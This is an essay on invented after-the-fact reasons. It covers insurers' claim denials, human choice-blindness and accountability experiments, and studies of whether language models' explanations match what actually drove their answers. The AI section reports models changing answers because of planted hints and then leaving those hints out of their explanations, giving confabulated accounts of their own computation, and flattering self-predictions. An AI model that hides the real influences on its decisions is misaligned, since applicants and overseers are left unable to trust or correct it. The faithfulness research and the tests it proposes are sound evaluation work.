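In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied its *Collier* decision to Cigna in *Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan*. Marc Roggenkamp wanted surgery to put artificial discs in two places in his spine. Cigna refused to approve it, repeating in every letter that there were not enough studies and citing only its own coverage policy, which classed the operation as experimental. The plan defined "experimental" differently, as a treatment still under evaluation or lacking regulatory approval. The trial judge thought it reasonable to conclude that the surgery met this definition too. The Ninth Circuit called that a post-hoc rationalization, because Cigna had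 never applied the plan's definition, and ordered Cigna to reconsider the claim under it.

Kisting-Leung had lost her claim for benefits because she relied on a coverage policy instead of her plan, and Cigna lost to Roggenkamp for much the same mistake. The ruling for Roggenkamp isn't binding precedent, and the claim did not go through PxDx. But PxDx also relies on coverage policies, so Cigna could face the same difficulty wherever a policy and a plan differ.

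An insurer that signs first and looks for a medical reason later therefore has limited time to find one. When van Terheyden appealed within Cigna, a second medical director upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This was a poor reason, since the test is how a doctor finds a deficiency. But a doctor had now given a reason specific to van Terheyden, and he could answer it. He took the case to an outside reviewer, who found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. If Cigna had first given the second director's reason in an ERISA lawsuit, a court following *Collier* would have ignored it.

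ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. When patients don't appeal, no doctor ever forms such a reason, if the patients' account is right.

### Were the denials right anyway?

Cigna's main defence is that PxDx identified claims Cigna had "a right to deny", a phrase it quotes from ProPublica's article. Cigna also pleads that its decisions were reasonable and followed the terms of the plans.

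This is a good answer to a demand for money, because a plan that covers only necessary care doesn't owe anyone the price of an unnecessary test, however carelessly the insurer denied it. But it doesn't adequately answer the claim that Cigna broke its promise to have a doctor make the determination. Someone who pays for a house survey and gets a signed report from a surveyor who never visited has a fair complaint even if the house turns out to be sound. The remedy may be smaller, as it was for Christine McKennon. Drozd held that the patients could at least seek an order making Cigna change how it handles claims.

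It is also unclear how many of the denials were right. Van Terheyden's was wrong, but one case isn't enough to estimate the error rate. For a fair test, independent doctors could review the patients' records for a random sample of the 300,000 claims, without knowing what Cigna had decided. If they agreed with Cigna 95% of the time, about 15,000 of the denials would still have been wrong.

Cigna says its directors would reverse a denial on appeal if new information showed the test was necessary. So it must hold that the first decision was right given what the patient's doctor had submitted. Perspectivists about reasons might accept this, because they think a decision can be justified by what the decision-maker knew. But the defence is weaker if Cigna designed the process so that nobody would look at the records.

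Without PxDx, Cigna might not have made even some of the denials that were medically correct. The school board that dropped Doyle had to prove that it would probably have made the same decision without his phone call. According to figures in Cigna's 2014 presentation, each denial of the nerve test would save about $135, which is less than an ordinary review could cost. If Cigna had needed a doctor to consider each of those claims properly, it might well have kept paying them all. Some patients may therefore have had to pay for the test only because Cigna found a cheaper way to deny claims, even if a careful doctor would have agreed with the denial. No court has examined those figures, and they cover only one test.

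Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, and that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. That is a serious argument for using a list, but a plan can use a list without having a doctor sign the denials. Where state law allows it, the plan could tell members that software will deny claims that don't match the list, and that a doctor will read the file of anyone who appeals. The denial letter could then give the mismatch as the reason and say that no doctor had looked at the claim yet. More than 5% of patients might appeal if they knew that.

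## How people invent reasons for their own choices

A doctor who reads a patient's file on appeal can report their judgment honestly but may still be wrong about what led to it. The same is true of a loan officer who sees a model's recommendation to refuse, reads the application and refuses. When the applicant asks why, the officer mentions four employers in three years. The manager in the earlier example gave the same answer, but found the job history only after the model's decision. This officer had the job history available while deciding, but may have refused because of the recommendation and noticed the job history only while looking for something to support it. The answer would then be a confabulation, though the officer wouldn't know it.

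### Choosing one face and explaining another

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden got people to explain choices they had never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, participants picked it up and had to say why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to slide over the rejected photograph instead.

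The experimenter performed the trick badly for two participants, who saw through it, so the researchers discarded their results. Participants noticed 46 of the remaining 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Afterwards the researchers interviewed everyone, described the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Counting these late claims, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps.

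Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. The detection rates for two and five seconds did not differ significantly. People with unlimited time noticed more, but they still noticed at most 27% of the swaps as they happened, even when the faces were fairly dissimilar. Across the whole experiment, the similarity of the two faces did not affect how often people noticed. Johansson and colleagues named this failure to notice "choice blindness".

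They also compared the explanations people gave for swapped and real choices. Raters who didn't know which were which scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ. The explanations also did not differ in length, or in how often people laughed or could give no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations.

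Some explanations were certainly false because they mentioned something that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others were certainly about the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Still others, such as a remark about a nice face, could have applied to either woman.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their results, in which people normally confabulate and any claim that a report is truthful needs proof. The experiment can't establish that, because nobody knew the true reasons for the choices that weren't swapped. But it shows that people can explain a choice they never made as confidently and in as much detail as one they did make. So an applicant shouldn't trust a loan officer's answer just because it is fluent and specific.

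### Did they notice and keep quiet?

Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps and were too polite to mention them. Of those who had reported no swap, 84% said they would have spotted one. This is weak evidence, because someone who had noticed and kept quiet would say the same. But many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned about the trick, which is harder to explain as politeness.

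Johansson and colleagues accept that they would probably have recorded more detections if they had asked a pointed question after every choice, and that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. They wanted to imitate ordinary life, in which nobody expects a trick. That is a fair defence, but another difficulty remains. When an experimenter misleads people into believing they chose a photograph, they can reasonably infer that whatever they like about it was their reason for choosing it.

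Officials can be in that position without being tricked. A medical director who finds their own signature on a denial has good evidence that they once judged the test unnecessary, even if they signed it in a batch without looking.

People also care very little about their choices between strangers' faces. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a survey about general principles or current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. After people had marked how far they agreed, the researchers secretly reversed the wording of two statements and left the marks in place. When they discussed the answers with the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

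Other researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment with mixed results. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues reported in 2017 that people in Argentina also accepted reversed answers to political questions, but were less confident about them than about their real answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. That conflicts with the finding on certainty in the face experiment, and suggests that people retain some of their original opinion. The Argentine team also found no change in how people intended to vote, although the Lund group had reported one in Sweden. The basic effect looks more reliable, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes it as persisting even when researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social effects.

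In the computer version described in *The right face at the wrong place*, participants explain their choice by selecting "eyes", "nose", "skin" or another feature from a list. Anyone who has to pick from a list will give a reason whether or not they had one. A loan officer with a checklist of reasons for refusing credit could do the same.

### Stockings and the limits of introspection

Choice blindness revived a claim from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgments, and instead guess from general ideas about what would make someone judge that way. In their best-known example, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when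 the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of "Telling More Than We Can Know" mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme carried on its work. They meant choice blindness experiments to fill that gap. The stocking experiment showed a pattern across a group, but not which shoppers were wrong about themselves. In a choice blindness experiment, a person who explains their choice by praising the dark hair of a woman they rejected is definitely wrong.

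Ben Newell and David Shanks criticized the stocking example in 2014, arguing that shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and compared each with the ones before. Position may therefore have affected their choice only through the order of those comparisons. If so, a shopper who denied choosing a pair *because* it was on the right was telling the truth. Position would help to explain the choice, as the age of the oldest account explained the lender's refusal, but it would not be the shopper's reason.

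There is also evidence that people sometimes know their own reasons quite well. Adam Morris and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who had chosen repeatedly between options with several features could say fairly accurately how much weight they had given each feature. A loan officer's work seems closer to those choices than to choosing between identical stockings, at least when no model has already recommended an answer.

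Some philosophers use choice blindness to defend opaque AI. They argue that if people can't report what drives their own decisions either, it is unfair to demand more of software than a plausible explanation after the fact. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that they go from claiming that people are *often* mistaken about their motives to claiming that human decisions are *never* more transparent than a machine's. The experiments support only the first claim. Peters also argues that people who state a reason tend to adjust their later conduct to fit it.

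### When people expect to have to explain themselves

Warning officials beforehand that someone will ask for their reasons may help stop them inventing reasons afterwards, but only under fairly narrow conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care more about accuracy and how people reached the decision than about a particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

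In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

An earlier experiment shows how much commitment matters. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the rest did so afterwards.

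The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who sees only that killing is wrong gets a 1, and someone who also has other concerns but doesn't connect them gets a 3.

| Who participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
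| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to justify their views to a stranger whose opinions they did not know, their thinking became more complex if they had not yet taken a position, and simpler if they had. Those who had already taken a position mostly listed reasons why they were right. When people knew the other person's views and had not yet taken a position, many took the easier course of moving their own opinions towards that person's.

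Everyone who expected to justify their opinions knew this before taking a position, so early warning was not enough. People also had to think before they committed themselves. A loan officer who knows that an auditor may ask questions, but clicks "refuse" first and writes the reasons later, belongs in the right-hand column.

The best score in the table is only 2.05 out of 7, and complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate. More recent results are mixed. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, asked 73 Israeli students whether to shoot the suspect in each of eight descriptions of possible attacks. Students who expected an interview about their reasons were somewhat more cautious. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance on the main measure (p = 0.06) but was clearer in a simple count of decisions to shoot. The difference came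 from students who had not expected to feel much shame if civilians died. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that accountability had no significant effect on moral judgments, whether people had to answer for their reasoning or for the outcome.

According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability reduces bias only if people know about it before they start and the bias comes from overlooking relevant information. Accountability therefore suits an officer who has skimmed the file, but it may not help one who has read everything and trusts the model too much.

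A lender could apply this research by telling officers in advance that an independent reviewer will question a sample of their decisions, and by having them write down their own view before they see the model's output. The reviewer would have to avoid revealing what the lender thinks of the model, because officers who know that management wants them to follow it can simply adopt management's view. Cigna reportedly expected few appeals, so its medical directors had little reason to think anyone would question them.

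Such reviews can also become a formality. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that holding intelligence analysts to account for their procedures can turn into a bureaucratic ritual, in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. Even if a review works, careful thought beforehand makes the officer more likely to have a good operative reason, but it doesn't guarantee that the officer will report it correctly.

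### Following an AI's advice

When a person decides with the help of an AI system, the real reason for the decision may be that the system recommended it. People seem reluctant to accept this about themselves. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people advice from ChatGPT about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice shifted their judgments, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites this as evidence that people underestimate ChatGPT's influence. A loan officer who follows a system's recommendation and says, "I would have refused anyway," may be making the same mistake.

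*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports what is probably the most relevant recent experiment. Participants received advice on a moral dilemma, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or a human moral advisor. They found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument did not make them more likely to follow it. They considered ChatGPT little of a moral authority, yet rated its advice more plausible than the human's.

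The researchers suspect that people welcome advice because it spares them a painful choice, and then rationalize by persuading themselves that the advice was sound. More plausible advice did not have a stronger effect, as it should have if people followed the advice because they found it plausible. This inference is reasonable but indirect. The researchers drew it from ratings, the dilemma was imaginary, and nobody had to explain a decision to a person it affected.

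*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports a conflicting result. The AI's answers alone had little influence, but people who saw its reasoning went along with it about as often as people give in to social pressure from other humans. The disagreement matters for deployers that show staff an explanation beside each score. If the explanation persuades an officer, it can become the officer's own reason, whether or not it is accurate. But if the score alone would have been just as persuasive, the officer may be rationalizing when they later quote the explanation.

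Two other studies collected people's reasons directly. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants explained decisions they had made after an AI agent tried to persuade them. Most gave personal or practical reasons, such as their usual donation habits. The share who mentioned the agent ranged from under 8% in one group to 48% in another. But leaving out the agent isn't always a mistake, because some of the people who didn't mention it would have made the same decision without it.

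*Would I regret being different?* (2025) asked participants how they would justify themselves if they were a new employee who had consulted either an AI or a human expert. Many shifted the blame by saying they had overestimated the expert or the AI. Those answers show which excuses people expect to work, and may be quite different from what people say about a real decision.

None of these experiments directly tests whether people who follow an AI recommendation at work misreport their reasons. Researchers could adapt the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which 65 students accept or reject each of eight AI suggestions about their writing and briefly justify every decision, while another 65 decide without giving reasons. That study tests whether writing a justification makes students less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. To test whether such justifications are accurate,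 researchers could give loan officers identical applications and choose the model's recommendation at random. If officers refused far more often when the model recommended refusal, but nearly all of them cited the applicant's job history and hardly any mentioned the model, many of their explanations would be leaving out the model's influence.

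## Do language models report why they answered as they did?

An experiment like that is easier to run on a language model than on loan officers, because researchers can give a model the same file twice with one line changed. They have run many such experiments since 2023, and the results matter to any deployer tempted to rely on a model's explanation of its own decisions. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and decides. When an applicant complains about a refusal, the manager can ask the model for the reason instead of searching the file, and will get a fluent answer in seconds.

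### Three things people call the model's reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The model produces its answer with this text as part of its input, so the text can affect the answer. An explanation that the manager requests afterwards can't have affected it. The same may be true of ChatGPT's rationales in the humanities grants case, which came after its yes or no.

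The third candidate is the computation inside the model, which produces the answer and both kinds of explanation. If there was an operative reason for a refusal, it was something in that computation. Researchers can't read the computation directly, but they can trace parts of it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the total and the other to work out its last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

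The schoolbook method does show that 95 is correct, but it isn't how the model got the answer. The model's explanation is a confabulation, which for language models means a fluent account that doesn't match what produced the answer. This does little harm with a sum, because there is only one right answer. A loan application has no single right answer, so a model could refuse it on one ground and then give a respectable case for refusing it on another.

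Anthropic also found cases where the model's written reasoning matched its internal computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps corresponded to an internal step that took the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

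Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed a calculation. It also took people a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a lender can't do that for every application it refuses.

### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test in 2023 that doesn't require looking inside the model. They added biasing features to questions, such as a pattern in the position of the answers, and found that these shifted the models' answers although the written reasoning didn't mention them. In the version that most researchers now use, the test has four steps:

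1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the professor.

The result is a disclosure rate, the share of switched answers whose explanations cite the cue. The third step shows that the cue made a difference, so researchers know one actual reason for the new answer, which they almost never know about an ordinary decision.

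In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which used six kinds of cue: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, information about how a grader would mark the answer, and an improperly obtained answer key. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of accuracy here, just as it wasn't when people explained choices they had never made.

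Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and disclosed the cue in 69.7% of them. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently disclose the cue more often.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 test. Young's cues were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and Young used a broader definition of disclosure. Judging the same answers by a second method raised the overall disclosure rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A deployer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's advertised disclosure rate unless the vendor also publishes the cues and the judging method.

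Models disclosed some kinds of cue much more often than others. They disclosed an improperly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. This is a problem for deployers because the cues disclosed less often are more like those found in real cases. A loan file, for example, may well contain a branch manager's opinion or an earlier refusal.

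Young also searched the written reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the cue. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for one answer, so the final answer didn't need to mention the cue again. Under either explanation, a lender that writes its letters from the final answer and deletes the reasoning loses the better evidence of what influenced the model.

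### Is a missing hint a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test doesn't distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, but it may be accurate about the influences it does mention.

The researchers first ran the hint test on three fairly small models and found that, as usual, at least 80% of the explanations omitted the cue. They then replaced the written reasoning in those explanations with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had helped to produce the answers even though it omitted the cue. Further analysis indicated that the reasoning could carry part of the cue's influence without naming it.

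Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation would mention the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. More attempts barely raised this chance when the cue was in the metadata or was a pattern of black squares.

An omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, but the hint test counts only cases in which the cue reversed the answer. A loan applicant gets one letter explaining a refusal, not 16. If a branch manager's note turned an approval into a refusal, and the letter lists three minor influences but omits the note, it leaves out what the applicant most needs to know. An American lender must give the *principal* reasons, so it couldn't excuse the omission by saying that the letter was incomplete.

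Another weakness of the test is that newer models follow planted cues less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark and offers a different test, with more encouraging results.

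### Explanations that help predict the next answer

An accurate explanation of a model's answer should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and gives the patient's age as the decisive factor, an observer can expect a different answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same.

Mayne and colleagues took pairs of real cases that differed in at most two respects, mostly from data on health, employment and income. One model decided the first case and explained its decision. Five other models predicted what it would decide in the second, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

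gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 86% accurate with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported gains of 11% to 37% for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. So every model's explanations carried some information about how it reached its answers.

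To test whether this information was specific to the model, they replaced its explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model that had taken no part in the decision provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Self-explanation has a real advantage, but a deployer would mostly gain a sensible account of why *any* capable model might decide that way.

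In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. An investigator who read only the first explanation would have found a neutral principle. Such cases do not seem typical, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing someone's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did.

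### Macbeth's taste in flats

Other researchers have given models preferences and then asked about them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose which of two flats to buy. The researchers randomly set how much weight each character gave to five features, such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how much each feature mattered when choosing as that character.

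The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it actually used, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the smaller model, the correlation was 0.50. Without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After further training on correct reports about some characters, the correlations for the other characters rose to 0.74 and 0.75, while the best comparable result for people is about 0.80. The extra training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled.

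This is the strongest evidence that a model can report what drives its choices. But the reports describe how much weight the model gives to different factors in general, not what decided a particular case, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The training that gave the models these preferences may also have taught them to describe themselves as having them. A lender might not care how the models produced the reports, as long as the reports were accurate.

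A lender can't infer from a model's good decisions that its explanations are accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) repeated the experiment on downloadable models and found that small models soon learned to choose well but gave reports that were worse than useless. Accurate reports appeared only in a model with 32 billion parameters, whose reporting accuracy rose sharply late in training, when its choices were improving only modestly.

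Some evidence suggests that models can also detect changes to their internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a concept such as "all caps" into the computation of Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes reported the intrusion and named the concept. The researchers warn that the rest of the model's account may still have been made up. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model almost always denied such insertions, detecting only 0.3% of them. When they first showed it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, with few extra false alarms.

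In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such reports are about the insertion itself. They added trials in which an unusual prompt, rather than a change to the model's internal state, pushed the model towards a concept. Four downloadable models often reported tampering anyway, so they may have been detecting only that something was odd. In August 2026, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reported a mostly negative result for eight models. A model's confidence in its reports about internal changes predicted whether they were right in only two of the eight.

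One discouraging result for deployers is that models predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with their behaviour. When the models were given only a general description of the situation, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28). Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering.

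This is consistent with what Mayne and colleagues found. Predicting how often it will misbehave is harder for a model than explaining its decision in a particular case, and the model has more incentive to give a flattering answer. But both studies found that much of what sounds like self-knowledge is general knowledge. If the manager asks whether the model ever penalizes applicants for their postcode, a reassuring answer is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

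### Changing the reasons by changing the instructions

Some researchers think a model's stated reasons are useful even if they misdescribe the computation. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues take accountability to mean giving an account to someone who can question and judge it. People judge one another by the explanations they offer, since nobody can inspect a mind. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore treat a model's rationales as "testimony" and keep them so that auditors can trace a bad decision to the training data or instructions behind it.

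The researchers tested three downloadable models, each with 9 to 12 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model further on rules about fairness and cheating, which came originally from online communities such as a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They trained another version on cynical opposites of those rules, written by a language model. All versions then faced dilemmas, such as whether to tell a job candidate that an unqualified rival had won through favouritism, and had to justify their choices.

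Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the justifications without knowing which version had produced them. The results for Meta's LLaMA model were as follows.

| Version of LLaMA | Instructions from the deployer | Main kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 40% rules and policy, 40% moral principle |
| Trained on cynical rules | None | 85% self-interest |
| Trained on cynical rules | Be honest and fair | 100% moral principle |
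| Original | Ignore such norms | 85% self-interest |

Each row is based on about 20 answers, so 85% means 17 of them. The other two models shifted in the same direction, but the Qwen model still gave mostly moral reasons after the cynical training, and many of the third model's answers were incoherent. The study is inconsistent about which choice is harmful. It describes confidentiality as the safe option when it sets up the dilemmas, but later counts concealment as misconduct. The shift in the models' reasons is clear enough whichever choice is harmful.

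Nguyen and colleagues conclude that responsibility lies partly with whoever configures the system, which seems right. But their results weaken the comparison with testimony. A deployer writes the instructions, and a sentence or two was enough to replace self-interest with principle in every answer they sampled. A court would give little weight to a witness whose employer could change the answers so easily. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the cynically trained models gave especially explicit and consistent reasons, which are harder to challenge than vague ones.

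If the lender told its model to give reasons that sound professional, the letters would probably improve, but readers couldn't tell from them whether the decisions had changed too.

### What a deployer could test

A deployer can't rely on the developer's documents to find out whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure different things, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such results systematically in its safety reports. Even good published results would not cover the lender's own instructions and files.

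The lender can run the hint test itself, using cues that might occur in its files. It could take a few hundred old applications, add a note in which a branch manager recommends refusal, and run each application ten times with the note and ten times without. It needs repeated runs because a model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the model refuses an application twice without the note and nine times with it, the note is making a difference. The lender can then count how many of the refusal letters mention the note. It should check the letters rather than the model's reasoning, because the applicant sees only the letter. It could run the same test with postcodes.

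It could also copy the test that Mayne and colleagues used. Loan officers would see the model's decision on one application, then predict its decision on a second real application that differs in one or two respects. Half of them would also see the model's explanation of the first decision. If the explanations don't improve the predictions, applicants learn nothing from them about how the model decides. As a third check, it could reword the instructions about tone and run the same files again. If this changes the reasons but not the decisions, the reasons came from the instructions.

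The lender would have to repeat these tests whenever it changed the model or the instructions. For every decision, it should record the model, the instructions and any reasoning the model wrote.

All of these tests yield averages, but an applicant wants to know about one refusal. The lender can rerun that application with the stated reason removed. If the letter cites four employers in three years, the lender can change the file to show one employer and see whether the model still refuses. It might still refuse because the applicant's debts were enough by themselves. If the letter also cites the debts, the lender should remove those too, first separately and then together with the job changes. If the model still refuses with every stated reason removed, something the letter leaves out was enough to cause a refusal.

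## The case for judging the justification instead of the motive

A lender could run all these tests and still not learn why its model refused a particular applicant. It might then stop looking for the operative reason and ask whether the refusal was a good decision. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and Julian Savulescu of the Uehiro Oxford Institute recommend something like this in *Justifiability and AI*, which the journal AI & Society accepted in April 2026. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

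1. An explanation of a decision should give the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker.
2. The usual explanation tools can't do this for a complex model. The simple model that a tool fits to one applicant's refusal would fail for other applicants, much as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following the rest of it.
3. Interpretable models would avoid the problem, but for data such as images or health records they may not exist.
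4. People can reasonably trust things they don't understand. They have taken paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully knows how it works. Nor is understanding enough for trust, since nobody would trust a perfectly transparent rule for allocating organs that penalized drivers of red sports cars.
5. A justification needs only justifying reasons, and people can supply those after the decision.
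6. So a person affected by an automated decision should have a right to a justification, not an explanation. People can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it.

Babic and colleagues compare judging the justification instead of the motive to an appeal in court. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, was too friendly to the police, but will still look only at the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion. They accept that evidence of a bribe would be different. But the trial judge wrote the opinion before anyone appealed, whereas with an opaque model there is no opinion to review until somebody writes one. The lender is therefore more like a US agency trying to defend an old decision with new reasons.

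Babic and colleagues also give the example of a child who throws a rock at a window. A parent who asks for an explanation wants to know why the child thought it was acceptable to throw the rock, not how the child's arm moved. Babic and colleagues take this to be a request for a justification, but it seems to me to be a request for the child's own reason. Suppose the house was filling with gas, and breaking the window saved the people inside. That justifies the throw, but it doesn't answer the parent's question unless the child knew about the gas.

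### What a lender would have to show

Babic and colleagues leave open which justifications are good enough and expect the answer to vary between industries. A lender that adopted their proposal would need at least two things: evidence that its model predicts defaults reliably, and a moral defence of how it distributes loans and refusals. People would have to write that defence instead of asking a language model for one, because Babic and colleagues doubt that software can or should settle moral questions.

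The lender would also have to be open about changing its rationale. Suppose a clinic short of flu treatment starts with the sickest patients, finds that it is turning away far more Black patients than white ones, and switches to treating the poorest. The clinic should still disclose and defend the switch, even if the final totals look balanced.

Babic and colleagues' main example is an automated queue for kidneys. The software gives the first 50 places to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. This order is hard to justify, though Babic and colleagues imagine someone trying to justify it if a lottery had assigned the places. They also allow that a hospital may hold that race should never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences.

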